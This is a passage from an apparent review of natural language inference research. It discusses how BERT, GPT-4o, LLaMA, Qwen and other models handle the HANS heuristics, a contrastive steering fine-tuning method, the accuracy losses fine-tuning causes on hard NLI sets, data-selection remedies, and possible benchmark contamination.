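| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | Sentences | 84 | 52 |
| | Sentences and graphs as text | 83 | 47 |
| | Graphs as text | 74 | 51 |

The graphs made GPT-4o answer "no" more often on both datasets. On HANS it gave 1,759 more negative answers and about 1,500 more correct ones. If x of the additional rejections were right and y were wrong, then

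x + y = 1,759 and x − y ≈ 1,500, so x ≈ 1,630 and y ≈ 130

On MNLI, GPT-4o gave 2,274 more negative answers and about 1,570 fewer correct answers overall, so roughly 350 of the added negative answers were right and 1,920 were wrong. These are net figures, but they show that answering negatively more often helped on HANS, where GPT-4o had been accepting too many hypotheses, and greatly reduced accuracy on ordinary pairs.

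The paper's explanation is that the graphs exaggerate differences in wording. One MNLI premise describes shopping malls where "everything you're looking for is available", and its hypothesis is that everything can be found inside a mall. The sentences agree, but their graphs score only 27.7 out of 100 for similarity because one sentence uses "look for" and the other uses "find".

BERT's accuracy on HANS was also near 50% with or without graphs. It answered "entailment" on about 95% of pairs when given sentences alone, and on about 13% when given sentences and graphs. BERT can score higher than the 52% baseline, because these models were fine-tuned for only three epochs and longer fine-tuning raises HANS scores.

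### Fine-tuning on a thousand MNLI pairs

Gao and colleagues (September 2026) fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI pairs, with the neutral and contradiction labels merged, and tested them on all of HANS. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that also use written advice about the task. None of the models received the advice at test time.

| Model | Training | MNLI matched | Supporting (s) | Contradicting (c) | d |
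|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 39 |
| | Advice in the prompt | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 41 |
| | Contrastive steering | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 | 46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 | 44 |
| | Advice in the prompt | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 43 |
| | Contrastive steering | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 49 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, nearly all the models' errors on HANS were false entailments, as with BERT. The training data could hardly have shown them that a premise can contain every word of a hypothesis without entailing it. At the rate in the full training set, a random sample of 1,000 pairs contains 0.66 exceptions to the lexical overlap heuristic on average, and about half of such samples contain none. The models' correct rejections probably came mainly from pre-training.

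These results do not show that fine-tuning created the bias, because they include no HANS scores for the models before fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They prompted LLaMA 3 8B, an earlier version, with only an instruction, and it averaged 84% on supporting pairs and 59% on contradicting ones. Its d of 43 is close to the fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1's 39. If the two versions are otherwise similar, fine-tuning mostly made the model more likely to answer "entailment" and did not much reduce its ability to distinguish supporting from contradicting pairs.

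Contrastive steering tries to supply in words what the examples leave out. Gao and colleagues wrote two pieces of advice. The good advice is to use the full meaning of both sentences and not to predict entailment merely because the hypothesis repeats words or a stretch of the premise. The bad advice is to do exactly that. For each training pair the program computes three cross-entropy losses on the correct label: L₀ for the pair alone, L₊ with the good advice in front and L₋ with the bad advice in front. It then minimises

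L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − γL₋)

where λ sets the weight of the advice and γ, fixed at 0.1, the weight of the bad advice. The minus sign rewards the model for giving the correct label a low probability when the bad advice is present.

Suppose λ is 0.5, and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 without advice and 0.95 with the good advice. If the probability with the bad advice is also 0.9, the total loss is 0.126. If the probability with the bad advice is 0.1, the total loss is 0.016. The loss therefore falls when the model separates the correct answer from the shallow rule. Because L₋ has no upper limit, the total loss can decrease indefinitely, so the program also caps the size of each update.

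The reward is crude for pairs that support the heuristic, because the bad advice leads to the right label there but the loss still pushes against it. Accuracy on these pairs nevertheless fell by at most about one point. Accuracy on contradicting pairs rose by 8.3 points for LLaMA and 5.2 for Qwen, and d rose by about 7 and 5. The models therefore became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, though they still accepted about half of the invalid inferences.

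The team did not use HANS to choose settings, but the advice names all three heuristics that HANS tests. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the method works on shortcuts nobody has identified. Most methods for debiasing encoders have the same limitation.

A synthetic task gives clearer evidence that subtracting L₋ matters. Its 200 training examples, such as the inputs 13 and 17 with the answer 15, fit both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". On test examples that separate the rules, the model followed the first rule 65.3% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 96.3% with contrastive steering. When the program added L₋ instead of subtracting it, and so minimised all three losses, the score was 60.0%. The paper does not report this comparison for HANS.

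### The same LLM before and after fine-tuning

Stacey and colleagues compared LLMs before and after fine-tuning, though not on HANS. Their six hard test sets were the three rounds of ANLI, WANLI, COPA-NLI (which covers likely causes and effects), and the implied entailments from INLI. After training on 10,000 SNLI pairs, GPT-4o-mini improved from 85.0% to 92.5% on SNLI but fell from 64.8% to 59.6% on the hard sets. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 82.4% to 92.6% on SNLI but fell from 76.9% to 65.9% on the hard sets.

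An appendix repeats the training with 10,000 MNLI pairs. The table puts both versions of GPT-4o-mini beside the original.

| Test set | Before fine-tuning | After SNLI | After MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 85.0 | 92.5 | 91.4 |
| MNLI matched | 84.6 | 86.9 | 90.7 |
| SciTail | 84.6 | 72.6 | 85.6 |
| FEVER | 73.5 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| INLI, other pairs | 87.3 | 80.2 | 86.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 77.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
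| ANLI, round 2 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 56.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 58.3 | 55.4 | 52.6 |
| WANLI | 64.9 | 60.6 | 65.5 |
| COPA-NLI | 63.6 | 56.2 | 50.1 |
| INLI, implied entailments | 60.8 | 61.4 | 47.1 |
| Average of the last six | 64.8 | 59.6 | 56.8 |

MNLI training preserved accuracy on the easier sets better than SNLI training did, probably because MNLI covers several genres. On the hard sets it lowered accuracy by 8 points, more than SNLI training did. Much of that loss came from COPA-NLI and the implied entailments. COPA-NLI contains each item twice, with the order of the two options reversed and the opposite label, so a model that always gives the same answer scores exactly 50%. The MNLI-trained model scored 50.1%, which suggests it gave the same answer almost every time.

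Low scores on implied entailments may also reflect a different labelling convention learned in fine-tuning, rather than a failure to understand the sentences. A model trained on MNLI could reasonably learn to label a hypothesis neutral when the premise only hints at it.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that the models saw three examples with written reasoning before fine-tuning and could reason in their answers, whereas the fine-tuned models had learned to give a label directly. Some of the loss may therefore come from no longer reasoning. Gemini may have lost more than GPT-4o-mini because its default settings made 13 passes through the training data, while GPT-4o-mini's made two.

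The choice of hard test sets matters less. Stacey and colleagues classed a test set as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which could exaggerate that model's decline. Applying the same threshold to GPT-4o-mini before fine-tuning would remove only the first round of ANLI from the hard sets, and the average loss from SNLI training would still be 4.0 points.

Training on more SNLI data neither worsened nor reversed the drop on the hard sets. GPT-4o-mini averaged 59.7% on them after 5,000 SNLI pairs and 59.6% after 20,000.

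### Sixteen examples or ten thousand

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. According to Stacey and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that larger models had better out-of-distribution accuracy when fine-tuned on 16 examples than when given 16 examples in the prompt.

Both results can hold because the studies differ in how many examples they used for fine-tuning and in what they compared it with. A model has little chance to learn the regularities of a corpus from 16 examples, while 10,000 examples contain thousands of hypotheses with the usual cues. Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prompt containing the same number of examples, and MNLI pairs in a prompt can themselves bias a model towards "entailment", as they did with GPT-3.5. Stacey and colleagues compared fine-tuning with a prompt that included reasoning.

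Fine-tuning can also help more when the starting model can barely do the task from a prompt, and do more harm when the model already does it well. Boglioni and colleagues' LLMs, fine-tuned on 128 MNLI pairs, reached at most 61.5% on HANS, so a small training set does not guarantee good generalisation.

The cleanest test would be to evaluate one LLM on HANS with the same prompt before and after MNLI training. Utama and colleagues did this with the encoder RoBERTa-large, and its accuracy fell.

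### Choosing better training pairs

Companies that offer fine-tuning of closed models let customers change only the data, so Stacey and colleagues looked for better data within a fixed budget of 10,000 pairs. Their most successful way of selecting existing pairs, uncertainty sampling, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the LLM on 10,000 SNLI pairs.
2. Use it to label another 10,000 and compute the entropy of its probabilities for each pair, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08.
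3. Take the 500 pairs with the highest entropy for each label and swap them for 1,500 random pairs from the original set.
4. Fine-tune the LLM again on the new set.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the hard sets by 1.45 points over five runs. Over 20 runs, the gain was smaller, at 0.94 points, but statistically significant. With MNLI as the training data, uncertainty sampling gained 1.42 points over five runs.

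The selection also brings in more doubtful labels, which a manual check found in 24% of 50 selected pairs, compared with 4% in ordinary SNLI data. Keeping only pairs that the first model had labelled correctly removed the benefit on the hard sets, perhaps because it also removed the most instructive pairs. Choosing pairs that the model had labelled wrongly did not help, and 54% of the labels on those pairs looked mistaken.

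The other remedy was to replace 1,500 pairs with new ones written by the LLM itself. Short, simple pairs raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the easier sets by 3.7 points but slightly lowered its average on the hard ones. Four-sentence premises, paired with hypotheses that depended on several parts of the premise, raised the hard average by 1.25 points for GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 for Gemini, but lowered it for a third model, Command R. In these experiments, the best data reversed roughly a quarter of the drop that fine-tuning had caused for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini on the hard sets.

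### Fine-tuned LLMs and encoders

Even after these losses, the LLMs did much better than encoders on the hard sets. DeBERTa-large, trained on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, averaged 48.4%, while the three LLMs, trained on 10,000 pairs, averaged between 59.5% and 65.9%. On SNLI itself, DeBERTa-large was slightly ahead, at 93.1%. Stacey and colleagues conclude that encoders are no longer suitable baselines for research on robustness.

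However, the hard sets put encoders at a disadvantage. ANLI's writers set out to fool encoders, and RoBERTa-large's uncertainty guided the construction of WANLI. COPA-NLI and the implied entailments do not have this problem, and the LLMs lead there too. On COPA-NLI, the LLMs scored 56 to 76% and DeBERTa-large scored 51.4%. On the implied entailments, the LLMs scored 59 to 67% and DeBERTa-large scored 45.8%.

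The ranking is different on HANS. RoBERTa-large reached 80% after ordinary training on all of MNLI, while the LLaMA and Qwen models that Gao and colleagues trained on 1,000 pairs scored 69.6% and 72.2%. RoBERTa-large was trained on nearly 400 times as many pairs, including all of MNLI's exceptions to the overlap heuristics, so these scores do not show which kind of model would generalise better from the same data. They do show that size and extensive pre-training do not make up for everything missing from a small training set.

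### Could LLMs have seen HANS?

HANS, its templates and 30,000 additional training pairs have been public since 2019, so the web text used to train an LLM may include any of them. Developers may also have trained the LLM on MNLI, in which case its score does not measure performance without MNLI training, even when the prompt contains only an instruction.

Exposure to the answers should raise HANS scores, so it cannot explain why fine-tuned LLaMA gets only 39% of contradicting pairs right. It could, however, have inflated high scores such as GPT-4o's 88%. Some results count against simple memorisation. A model that had memorised the published labels should do about equally well on all parts of the set, but GPT-4 scored 100% on contradicting lexical overlap pairs and 74% on contradicting subsequence pairs. Adding three unrelated MNLI pairs to the prompt also lowered GPT-3.5's score, which should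 not happen if the model had memorised the answers.

It is harder to rule out that LLMs have learned the HANS templates than that they have memorised individual pairs. A program can easily fill the templates with new words, but the resulting pairs would only expose a model that had memorised the old ones. Detecting a model that had learned which label each template takes would require new constructions. LLMs labelled 93 to 98% of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's new cue-free pairs correctly, so their success at inference does not depend on having seen the test. But those pairs do not test whether a model can choose the correct label when word overlap favours the wrong one, as half of HANS does.

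Memorised answers could also distort comparisons of scores before and after fine-tuning. If an LLM had memorised part of ANLI, fine-tuning might disrupt that memory and lower its score without reducing its ability. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on some of the test sets. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash's largest fall, from 85.1% to 58.8%, was on the implied entailments in INLI. That dataset appeared only in 2025, so the model is unlikely to have been trained on it.
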